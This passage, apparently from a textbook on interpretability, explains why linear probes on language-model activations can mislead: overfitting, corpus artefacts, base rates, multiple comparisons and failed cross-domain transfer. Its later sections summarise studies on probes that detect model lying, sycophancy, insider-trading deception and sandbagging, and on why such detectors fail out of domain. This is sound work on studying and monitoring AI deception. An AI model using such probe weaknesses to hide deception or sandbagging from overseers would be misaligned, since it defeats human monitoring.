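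The number of concepts in use at once may also differ. A board position involves the state of every square, while a sentence about tennis involves little of what a language model knows. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that describing a 128-dimensional activation in an Othello model sometimes took nearly 128 active latents. Earlier work on a language model with a 512-dimensional layer had typically needed 10 to 20. Zhang's transcoders needed only about 10 to 30 in the first five layers but 228 in the last, so the difference varies by layer. Still, a dictionary method that assumes few active latents may not work equally well on text and games.

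Othello also gives a model very little to memorise, because the same rules apply in every game and random play contains no facts about particular people. The athletes study could not fully explain how a model recalls facts that no rule predicts, so a clear account of how a network updates a board may not help explain how Pythia recalls Michael Jordan's sport.

As an intermediate step, Li and colleagues proposed studying language models whose training data happened to include game transcripts. A program could still compute every position, but the model would also store everything else it had learned.

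## Why concepts can look more separate in a small corpus than they are

A probe can separate basketball players from baseball players almost perfectly on a list of athletes and still do badly on newspaper text. How well researchers can tell one concept's activations from those of other concepts always depends on the inputs, and a small corpus can make the concepts look more separate than they are. The corpus may have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, or it may lack the concepts that would interfere. The concept may also be far more common in the corpus than elsewhere, or the wording of the prompts may reveal it. Researchers can also exaggerate the separation by trying many layers and plots and reporting only the best result.

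### More dimensions than examples

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels at all, including random ones. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out when this happens. Suppose a researcher gives each of $n$ points one of two labels, which is possible in $2^n$ ways. If the points are in general position in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat surface through the origin can separate is

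$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

General position means that any set of $d$ or fewer points is linearly independent, so no point in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first $n$ points that some surface separates. If such a surface can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the surface through a particular point uses up one dimension, so $C(n,d-1)$ of the old labellings count twice and

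$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$$

A single point can have either label, so $C(1,d) = 2$, and repeating the step gives the sum. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with proving the underlying geometric result in two and three dimensions in 1826.

A probe that also fits a constant has, in effect, one more dimension. In the Othello example from the previous section, a disc's owner (mine or yours) and the player to move give four combinations, which are four points in a plane. A linear probe with a constant can separate $C(4,3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings of these points. The two it cannot separate are the disc's colour and its reverse, which is why linear probes for black and white failed.

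When $n$ is no greater than $d$, the sum includes every term and $C(n,d) = 2^n$, so every labelling is separable. The 240 tennis prompts allow about $10^{72}$ labellings, and a linear probe on the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Pythia 2.8B could fit any of them perfectly if the activations were in general position. The same is true of the 1,500 athletes. Even if a researcher assigned their sports at random, a linear probe would reach 100% accuracy on the athletes used to train it.

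Real activations may not be in general position. If each activation were a player's vector plus a template's vector, the 240 tennis activations would span at most 52 dimensions, and a probe could not fit most labellings that varied across prompts about the same player. But a player's playing hand is the same in every prompt, and the 48 player vectors would normally still be independent, so the probe could fit any assignment of hands to players, including incorrect ones.

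In a large space, collecting more athletes helps little until their number $n$ approaches twice the number of dimensions $d$. Half of all labellings are separable when $n = 2d$, and the share falls steeply around that point. In 2,560 dimensions, nearly every labelling of 4,500 athletes is separable, but almost no labelling of 6,000 is. It is often easier to reduce the number of dimensions, without using the labels to choose which to keep, although the discarded dimensions may contain the concept. For 48 players, half of the labellings are separable in 24 dimensions, compared with about one in 80,000 in 10 dimensions.

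The main check is to test the probe on held-out athletes, where a probe fitted to random labels would do no better than chance. The probe that the athletes study built from an attention head doesn't have this overfitting problem.

### How much a probe can memorise

Held-out sentences may still share words or players with the training set, and a probe can memorise those. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe gains from this kind of memorising. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a fixed random tag, like the random hands in the tennis example, and drew the tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones. They defined

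$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags could therefore come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training and is a popular way to limit overfitting, did not reliably widen the gap between accuracy on the real tags and on the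 random ones.

The larger probe also often mistagged words in company names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them. If so, the distinction came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Memorising can also distort comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 compared with 31.4). The first layer may be no better at representing grammar, but it is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily and use that to guess the tag. The same explanation could apply if handedness is easiest to read in an early layer.

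One player's random label doesn't help predict another's. If the researcher holds out whole players, accuracy on the control task should therefore be close to chance, and selectivity is just the accuracy above chance on the real task. The control task is more useful when the same players have to appear in both the training and test sets, as when testing a new template.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions how well control tasks imitate real ones. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The paper argues that the best strategy is then to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which is not much like language. This objection is weaker for athletes, because a player's handedness is the same in every sentence.

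*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, and reports that this measure needs less tuning.

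Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, but in a testbed with confounds, high selectivity is not a reliable sign that the activations encode the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as one. In the unbalanced tennis list described earlier, a probe that detected only the tour would get handedness right for 83% of players. With random labels, it would get about 50%, so it would have a selectivity of 33 points without detecting handedness.

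A more specific control can deal with this. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position.

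The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The tennis researcher could likewise shuffle the playing hands within each tour, so that a probe that detects only the tour would do no better than its control.

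### Concepts missing from the corpus

A probe trained on basketball and baseball players learns only how those two groups differ, so its training doesn't determine how it scores a recipe or a legal contract.

Having fewer athletes than dimensions makes this worse. The activations of 1,500 athletes can span at most 1,500 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,060 of Pythia's 2,560 unused. A researcher could add any vector from the unused dimensions to the probe's weights without changing any athlete's score, but the scores for other texts might change greatly. Common training methods keep this part of the weights at zero by convention, regardless of what the model represents there. Other texts can also vary along the dimensions that the athletes use.

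Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the apparent meaning of a direction can depend on the corpus. They gave BERT, a language model from Google, 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers in the final layer at a special token meant to represent the whole sentence. They then picked a neuron and read the sentences that activated it most strongly.

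Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. A researcher who had only the Quora questions might well have concluded that the neuron represented songs.

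To find out whether this was typical, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences for a direction or drawn at random.

| What selected the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
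|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. It is more worrying that the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for neurons, since nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how the data is arranged in activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Sentences on similar subjects also lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a subject, which depends on the region the corpus occupies. Annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there, since one found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found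 1.6.

The team distinguished global concept directions, which work on any text, from dataset-level directions, which work only in the region that one corpus occupies. They tested for both by sorting the sentences in each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counting how often particular words appeared in each group. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the corpus, the word became steadily more or less common across the groups, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some global directions exist, but most trends found in one corpus did not hold in the others.

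The study makes it seem less exceptional that the "baseball neuron" also responded to the heading "External Links", but it does not show that a direction found with athletes will fail elsewhere. It covered one model and mainly one layer, and it examined only the sentences that scored highest on each direction.

An invented example shows how missing concepts can inflate a score. Suppose that basketball moves the activation by 4 units along some direction, and that random variation has a standard deviation of 1 with or without the concept. If both groups follow a normal distribution, then

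$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the shift, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$, the AUC is 0.998.

General text contains many other concepts, and superposition means that some of their directions will overlap with the basketball direction. Suppose these concepts add independent variation along the basketball direction, with a standard deviation of 3. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$ and the AUC falls to about 0.81, even though the model still represents basketball with the same shift of 4 units.

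Many small overlaps can add up to this much interference. A hundred independent concepts that each contribute a standard deviation of 0.3 together contribute a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3^2} = 3$. In prompts that all use the same sentence, nearly all of these concepts are either always present or always absent, so they add the same amount to every activation and the probe's constant cancels it out.

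The lower score describes only one direction in the activation. A probe trained on general text as well as athletes might find another direction with less interference. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. The comparison should include text about closely related concepts, which for basketball might be volleyball reports, articles about tall people and stories about Chicago. Researchers have to measure how much accuracy probes lose in a new domain.

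### How common the concept is

Curated prompt sets usually contain a concept in half or a third of the prompts, but most concepts are rare in ordinary text. Take another invented probe, which detects 95% of the texts that contain a concept and gives a false alarm on 2% of the others. If $\pi$ is the share of texts with the concept, the probe's precision (the share of flagged texts that really contain it) is

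$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)}$$

The probe's precision is 98% when half the prompts contain the concept, but only about 5% when one text in a thousand does. In 100,000 texts at that lower rate, the probe would correctly flag 95 of the 100 with the concept and wrongly flag 1,998 of the other 99,900. A researcher who read the flagged texts would conclude that the probe detects something else, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same as in the testbed.

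Balanced accuracy and AUC don't reveal the problem, because neither depends on how common the concept is. A small testbed also has too few examples to measure the false alarm rate precisely. If a probe gives no false alarms on 120 prompts without the concept, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 texts without the concept and no false alarms on any of them. Those texts should be the kind the probe will be used on.

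Rarity and missing concepts make each other worse. In the basketball example with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold that catches 95% of basketball texts wrongly flags about 1% of the others. With the extra variation, a threshold that catches 95% wrongly flags 65%. If one text in a thousand is about basketball, only about one flagged text in 680 will be, which is hardly better than picking texts at random.

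### Words that give away the label

In a small corpus, a concept and the words for it tend to appear together. Suppose a researcher writes 40 descriptions of lets and 40 of faults, and the phrase "clipped the net" appears in 38 of the lets but only 2 of the faults. Searching for that phrase would tell them apart with 95% accuracy. A probe with the same accuracy might be detecting only the phrase, which is present in the activations from the first layer because the model has to represent its input. In a larger corpus, balls also clip the net during rallies, and many writers describe a let without using the phrase.

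Names can also carry information that looks like knowledge. Earlier research found that linear probes can predict where a place is from a model's activations, which some people take as a sign that models contain a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats one of these experiments on Pythia-160M. $R^2$ measures the quality of the predictions, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location.

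The vectors for the tokens in a place name gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. When the researchers kept those vectors but gave all the layers random weights, the last layer still gave about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but much of the information the probe uses was already in the token vectors.

A researcher can check whether a probe is relying on the prompts' wording by training a second probe on the token vectors alone, or a simple classifier on the words of the prompts. Only the improvement over these baselines can count as something the layers computed. In a tennis corpus, the researcher can also break the link between the words and the concept by including prompts about faults where the serve clips the net, and prompts about lets that don't mention the net.

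The layers may add something even when the baseline is strong. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer. The probe on the untrained network seems to have relied more on recognising individual words.

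### The best of many layers and plots

Papers often illustrate separation with a plot in which each concept forms its own cluster. Making the plot requires reducing thousands of dimensions to two, and the choice of method can create the clusters. If the activations for 48 tennis players are linearly independent, there is a linear projection that puts each player at any point the researcher chooses. A projection fitted to the labels can therefore always separate left-handers and right-handers into two tidy groups, even if the labels are random.

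Principal component analysis is safer because it picks the directions in which the activations vary most, without using the labels. But the researcher can still choose which components to show. Twenty components make 190 pairs, so for a model with 32 layers there are 6,080 possible plots. Some are likely to show a split between left-handers and right-handers by chance. As with choosing a layer for a probe, the researcher can guard against this by choosing the plot with some of the players and drawing it with the others.

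A 2009 neuroscience study demonstrated this problem with a dead salmon. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods that were common at the time. They found places in the brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because the analysis did not correct for the large number of places it tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the same kind of result in a BERT network with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether each principal component at each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. With 12 layers and 20 components per layer, for example, there would be 240 comparisons, and about 12 would pass by chance.

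A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The researchers left it out to show what happens without it, and they expect it would remove these findings. The correction doesn't solve the harder cases, in which a probe does much better than guessing but no better than a probe on an untrained network.

### Comparing the result with untrained networks

For those cases, the paper proposes applying the whole method to many randomised copies of the network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_b$ be the score on the randomised copy $b$, out of $B$ copies. Then

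$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If a probe scores 90% on the trained network and 3 of 100 randomised copies reach 90% or more, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty copies can give a value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. If the researcher chose the best of 32 layers in the trained network, the comparison is fair only if they also choose the best layer in each copy.

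The researchers ran this test on probes for the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews. Every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but none differed significantly from 100 networks with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. BERT may still have information about sentiment. Reviews contain words like "wonderful" and "awful", and random layers preserve enough information about the words for a probe to use. The trained network's advantage also tended to grow in later layers, so a larger test might detect it.

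The type of randomisation determines what the test can show. Replacing all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the token vectors and randomising the layers shows what the layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted anything. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This is a good test of claims about individual neurons, but not of an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with random directions for much the same purpose, and the neurons did no better.

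Comparison with a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, and it doesn't address some of the problems with small corpora. A probe for basketball could easily beat every random copy on the list of athletes and still give thousands of false positives on general text, because the random copies were tested on the same narrow inputs.

According to the paper, a more fundamental problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. In its example, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output stays correct, so A seems to explain the behaviour. Switching off A instead also leaves the output correct, so B seems to explain it equally well. More data from switching off one place at a time would not settle the question, but setting either A or B to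 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that the network uses both.

The paper therefore proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which inputs and questions it covers, report how uncertain it is, compare it with suitable random alternatives, and list the other explanations that fit equally well. These requirements do not apply to exploratory work, whose purpose is to find ideas rather than test them. A researcher may look through all 6,080 plots for a promising split between left-handers and right-handers, as long as they then test whether it holds in a new group of players.

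## Whether probes trained in one domain work in another

Testing a probe for handedness on new tennis players can show that it did more than fit chance patterns in the tennis players it was trained on, but not whether it detects left-handedness in general. To find that out, the researcher can try it on badminton players. Badminton is a held-out domain because the training data contained no badminton players.

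Most published tests of whether probes transfer between domains are about truth. Researchers train a probe on one subject to tell true statements from false ones, or a model's correct answers from its mistakes, and then test it on other subjects. Some transfer almost perfectly, some do no better than guessing, and a few are wrong on nearly every example.

### Running the test

The researcher should first test the tennis probe on tennis players left out of its training, and then on badminton players. It also helps to train a separate probe on badminton players. Suppose the tennis probe has an AUC of 0.95 on tennis players and 0.55 on badminton players. If the badminton probe reaches 0.95, the activations contain information about which hand badminton players use, and the tennis probe fails to detect it. If the badminton probe also gets 0.55, the activations may not contain that information,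 which would explain the tennis probe's low score.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. In tennis, left-handers might score 2 on average and right-handers −2, so the researcher sets the threshold at 0. If every score is 3 points higher in badminton, the averages become 5 and 1. The AUC stays the same, but the probe labels most right-handers as left-handed. The researcher can correct the threshold with a few labelled examples from badminton, but fixing a poor ranking requires a different direction.

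With more domains, a researcher can train a probe on tennis, cricket and table tennis together and test it on badminton. A clue that works only in tennis is then less useful during training, because it doesn't help with the other two sports.

### Correct answers in seven tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. They took activations from Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each answer. Four of their seven datasets covered general topics (NQ, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), one biology (BioASQ) and two mathematics (GSM8K and SVAMP).

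Probes for NQ, SimpleQA and TriviaQA worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh also gave much lower scores than training on the seventh. The team then tried a probe made of 16 small networks and a component that chose among them. It did no better than a linear probe, even when the team tuned its settings on the held-out task.

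The thresholds transferred poorly too. The team wanted probes trained on the other tasks to accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, but in the worst fifth of cases they accepted 69% or more. A more cautious threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of correct answers.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUC was 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

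*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports that truth probes mostly keep working when the register changes, such as from formal to everyday language, but have trouble with negation and with text from another corpus.

### What the angle between two probes can miss

Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by the angles between their probes. The cosine similarity of two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

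$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

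"Orthogonal" seems too strong for these values. Two random directions in the Qwen model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.4 would be a considerable overlap.

Low similarity also doesn't rule out good transfer, because cosine similarity gives every dimension equal importance. In an invented example, an activation has three independent dimensions with variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01. Two probes with weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04. But the second and third dimensions barely vary, so both probes rank examples almost entirely by the first, and their scores have a correlation of 0.998.

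Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations in the test domain:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Among probes for Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data predicted transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Cosine similarity was near zero both for a pair that transferred with an AUC of 0.99 and for one that reached only 0.60. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lay in fewer than 100.

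The close fit is partly expected, because if a probe trained on badminton ranks badminton players almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely match it must also rank them well. The weighted measure also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain. A researcher with those labels can test the old probe on them directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for replacing the test.

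Azizian and colleagues offer two other pieces of geometric evidence. They trained sparse probes, which use only a few dimensions, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their dimensions. However, if several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep any one of them, so two probes can detect the same property through different dimensions. They also found that activations for different tasks form separate clusters. That alone wouldn't lower the AUC, since moving a whole cluster adds the same amount to every score in it.

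### Scores below chance

Ying and colleagues tested probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is an empirical truth, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a fictional one. Probes trained and tested on the same type had AUCs above 0.95, and probes trained on any one type also worked well on the others. The transfer scores may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the layer and the kind of probe partly by how well the probes transferred between these types.

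The same probes did little better than chance, with AUCs of around 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. For what the team called expectation-inverted lying, they asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. False statements then met the user's expectation, so the team labelled them as honest and labelled true statements as lies.

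A probe trained on the expectation-inverted examples had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, where 0.5 is chance. It ranks a random pair of examples with opposite labels the wrong way round about 72% of the time, so reversing its sign would give an AUC of about 0.72. The probe therefore detects something related to truth, but its scores run opposite to the test labels. This makes sense because true statements were labeled as lies in its training data.

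A low score on a small test set may be due to chance. With six left-handed and six right-handed badminton players, a probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.28 or lower about one time in ten. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a score that low on 600 true and 600 false statements, which is roughly the size of most of these test sets.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi report a more extreme reversal in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, so the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

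A simple explanation is that the early probes detect whether the city and the country belong together. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The city and country match when

$$m = t\,p$$

is 1. For plain statements, $m$ equals $t$, so a probe for matching looks like a perfect probe for truth. For negated statements, $m$ equals $-t$, and the same probe gets everything backwards. The colour of an Othello disc was a product of the same form.

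Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the non-reversing direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the non-reversing share became the larger. From those layers on, probes trained on plain statements also worked well on negated ones.

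Testing a single layer can therefore mislead. The probes scored almost perfectly on plain statements from layer 4, so a researcher could not have told from those scores that the layer was too early. The truth of arithmetic equations became readable only in later layers. Testing many layers is safer, as long as the held-out domain is not used to choose the best one. The tennis researcher could use table tennis to choose the layer and keep badminton for the final test.

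### Probes and features that transfer

A probe used to decide when a model should give up on a mathematics problem did transfer well. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small two-layer network to predict, at every token of a model's reasoning, whether the final answer would be correct. The model stopped if the predicted chance of a correct answer fell below a threshold. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

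OlympiadBench is much harder than GSM8K for Phi-3-mini, which solved 16% of its problems compared with 87% for GSM8K. When a probe trained on OlympiadBench made the model skip 90% of the OlympiadBench problems, the model solved 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. A probe trained only on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench. The gap was slightly larger when probes trained on OlympiadBench were tested on GSM8K, but the transferred probes still beat every alternative method.

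Davidov and colleagues suggest that the probe detects general signs of eventual success. But both datasets are mathematics, and they may share simpler clues, such as solution length. The paper cites earlier findings that wrong reasoning tends to be longer than correct reasoning, so a probe that detected signs of a long solution might work on both. The result doesn't contradict the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues found between mathematics and other subjects.

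Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a feature that covers more varied subjects. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the cases in between.

They then searched SAE latents at the last token of each name. For latent $j$ and entity type $t$, they calculated

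$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$$

where $f$ is the share of entities for which the latent is active. A latent that is active for 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 on players. The team ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types, so a latent that worked for players but not for songs would rank low. They did the same with the sign reversed to find latents for unknown entities. The best latents were in the middle layers, and the team found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

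This search shows that some latents separate known from unknown entities in all four types. It isn't a test on a held-out domain, because the team used all four types to choose the latents, though it set aside some entities of each type for testing. It also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the latents for unknown entities were more active on these, as expected. A stricter test would be to choose a latent using films, cities and songs and then try it on players.

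Interventions give stronger evidence that the model uses these latents. When the team increased the activation of the latent for unknown entities, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost every question about all four entity types, including where LeBron James was born. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The intervention also reduced some heads' attention to the entity's name. These heads copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, as L16H20 did in the athletes study, so the latent may help determine whether the model retrieves a fact.

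Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predicted when a model was about to give a wrong answer. The best one had an AUC of 0.73. They left out the players because the chat model refused nearly all questions about them.

Perfect transfer can be a sign that a probe is detecting the wording of the prompts instead of the intended concept. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that separates Qwen2.5-1.5B's honest answers from its lies in geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each subject. The AUC was 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subject. But every subject used the same template to make the model lie, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template. The AUC was also at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, which makes it more likely that the probe relied on the wording. In a sports testbed, transfer from tennis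 to badminton would not rule out this explanation if every prompt had the same form.

### Close and distant concepts

Successful transfer is more surprising when the domains are more different. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared distant subjects with close ones using distances between activations. They divided the average distance between sentences on different subjects by the average distance between sentences on the same subject, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. They used 100 sentences per subject and activations from each model's final layer.

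| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that related subjects lie closer together, but the evidence is mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio for the two fields of computer science is slightly lower than the ratio for computer science and Shakespeare, but in BERT it is slightly higher. The comparison of computer science with Shakespeare also mixes subject with style, because it sets textbook definitions against lines such as "Brevity is the soul of wit".

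A probe could still work on hateful tweets despite their near-zero separation. In the invented basketball example, a shift of 4 units along one direction gave an AUC of 0.998. If the activation had 2,880 dimensions with the same random variation in each, the ratio of ordinary distances would be only about 1.001, because the other 2,879 dimensions contribute nearly all of the distance. Conversely, large differences in subject and style raise the ratio without showing that a probe has found the right concept.

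### Keeping only some of the directions

If a probe fails in a new domain because it relies on details of its training domain, removing those details should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which the model sometimes lies, then tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly.

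They first reduced the role-playing activations to their 100 largest principal components. Probes trained on the new datasets using these components still reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the components retained the necessary information. They then searched for the components that gave a role-playing probe the best results on each new dataset. With 8 to 15 components, the role-playing probe performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the new data. The search used labels from the new datasets, so these results don't measure how well a role-playing probe would transfer without them.

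To choose components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight role-playing examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. They had it describe the difference and rate how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs, and trained a new probe on the role-playing data using only those.

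| Test dataset | All dimensions | 19 chosen components | Best found with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

For the insider trading reports, the 19 components closed 78% of the gap between 0.706 and 0.929, reaching 0.881. For sandbagging, they closed 25% of the gap, and the probe was still weak. The original probe already had an AUC of 0.874 on the other insider trading dataset, so there was little left to gain.

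The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were of little use elsewhere, since a probe restricted to them transferred no better than the original. This suggests that the original probe relied on surface features of the role-playing scenarios, even though the same activations contained more general differences between honest and deceptive answers. Component size did not explain the improvement, because the 19 largest components did much worse on both datasets in the table.

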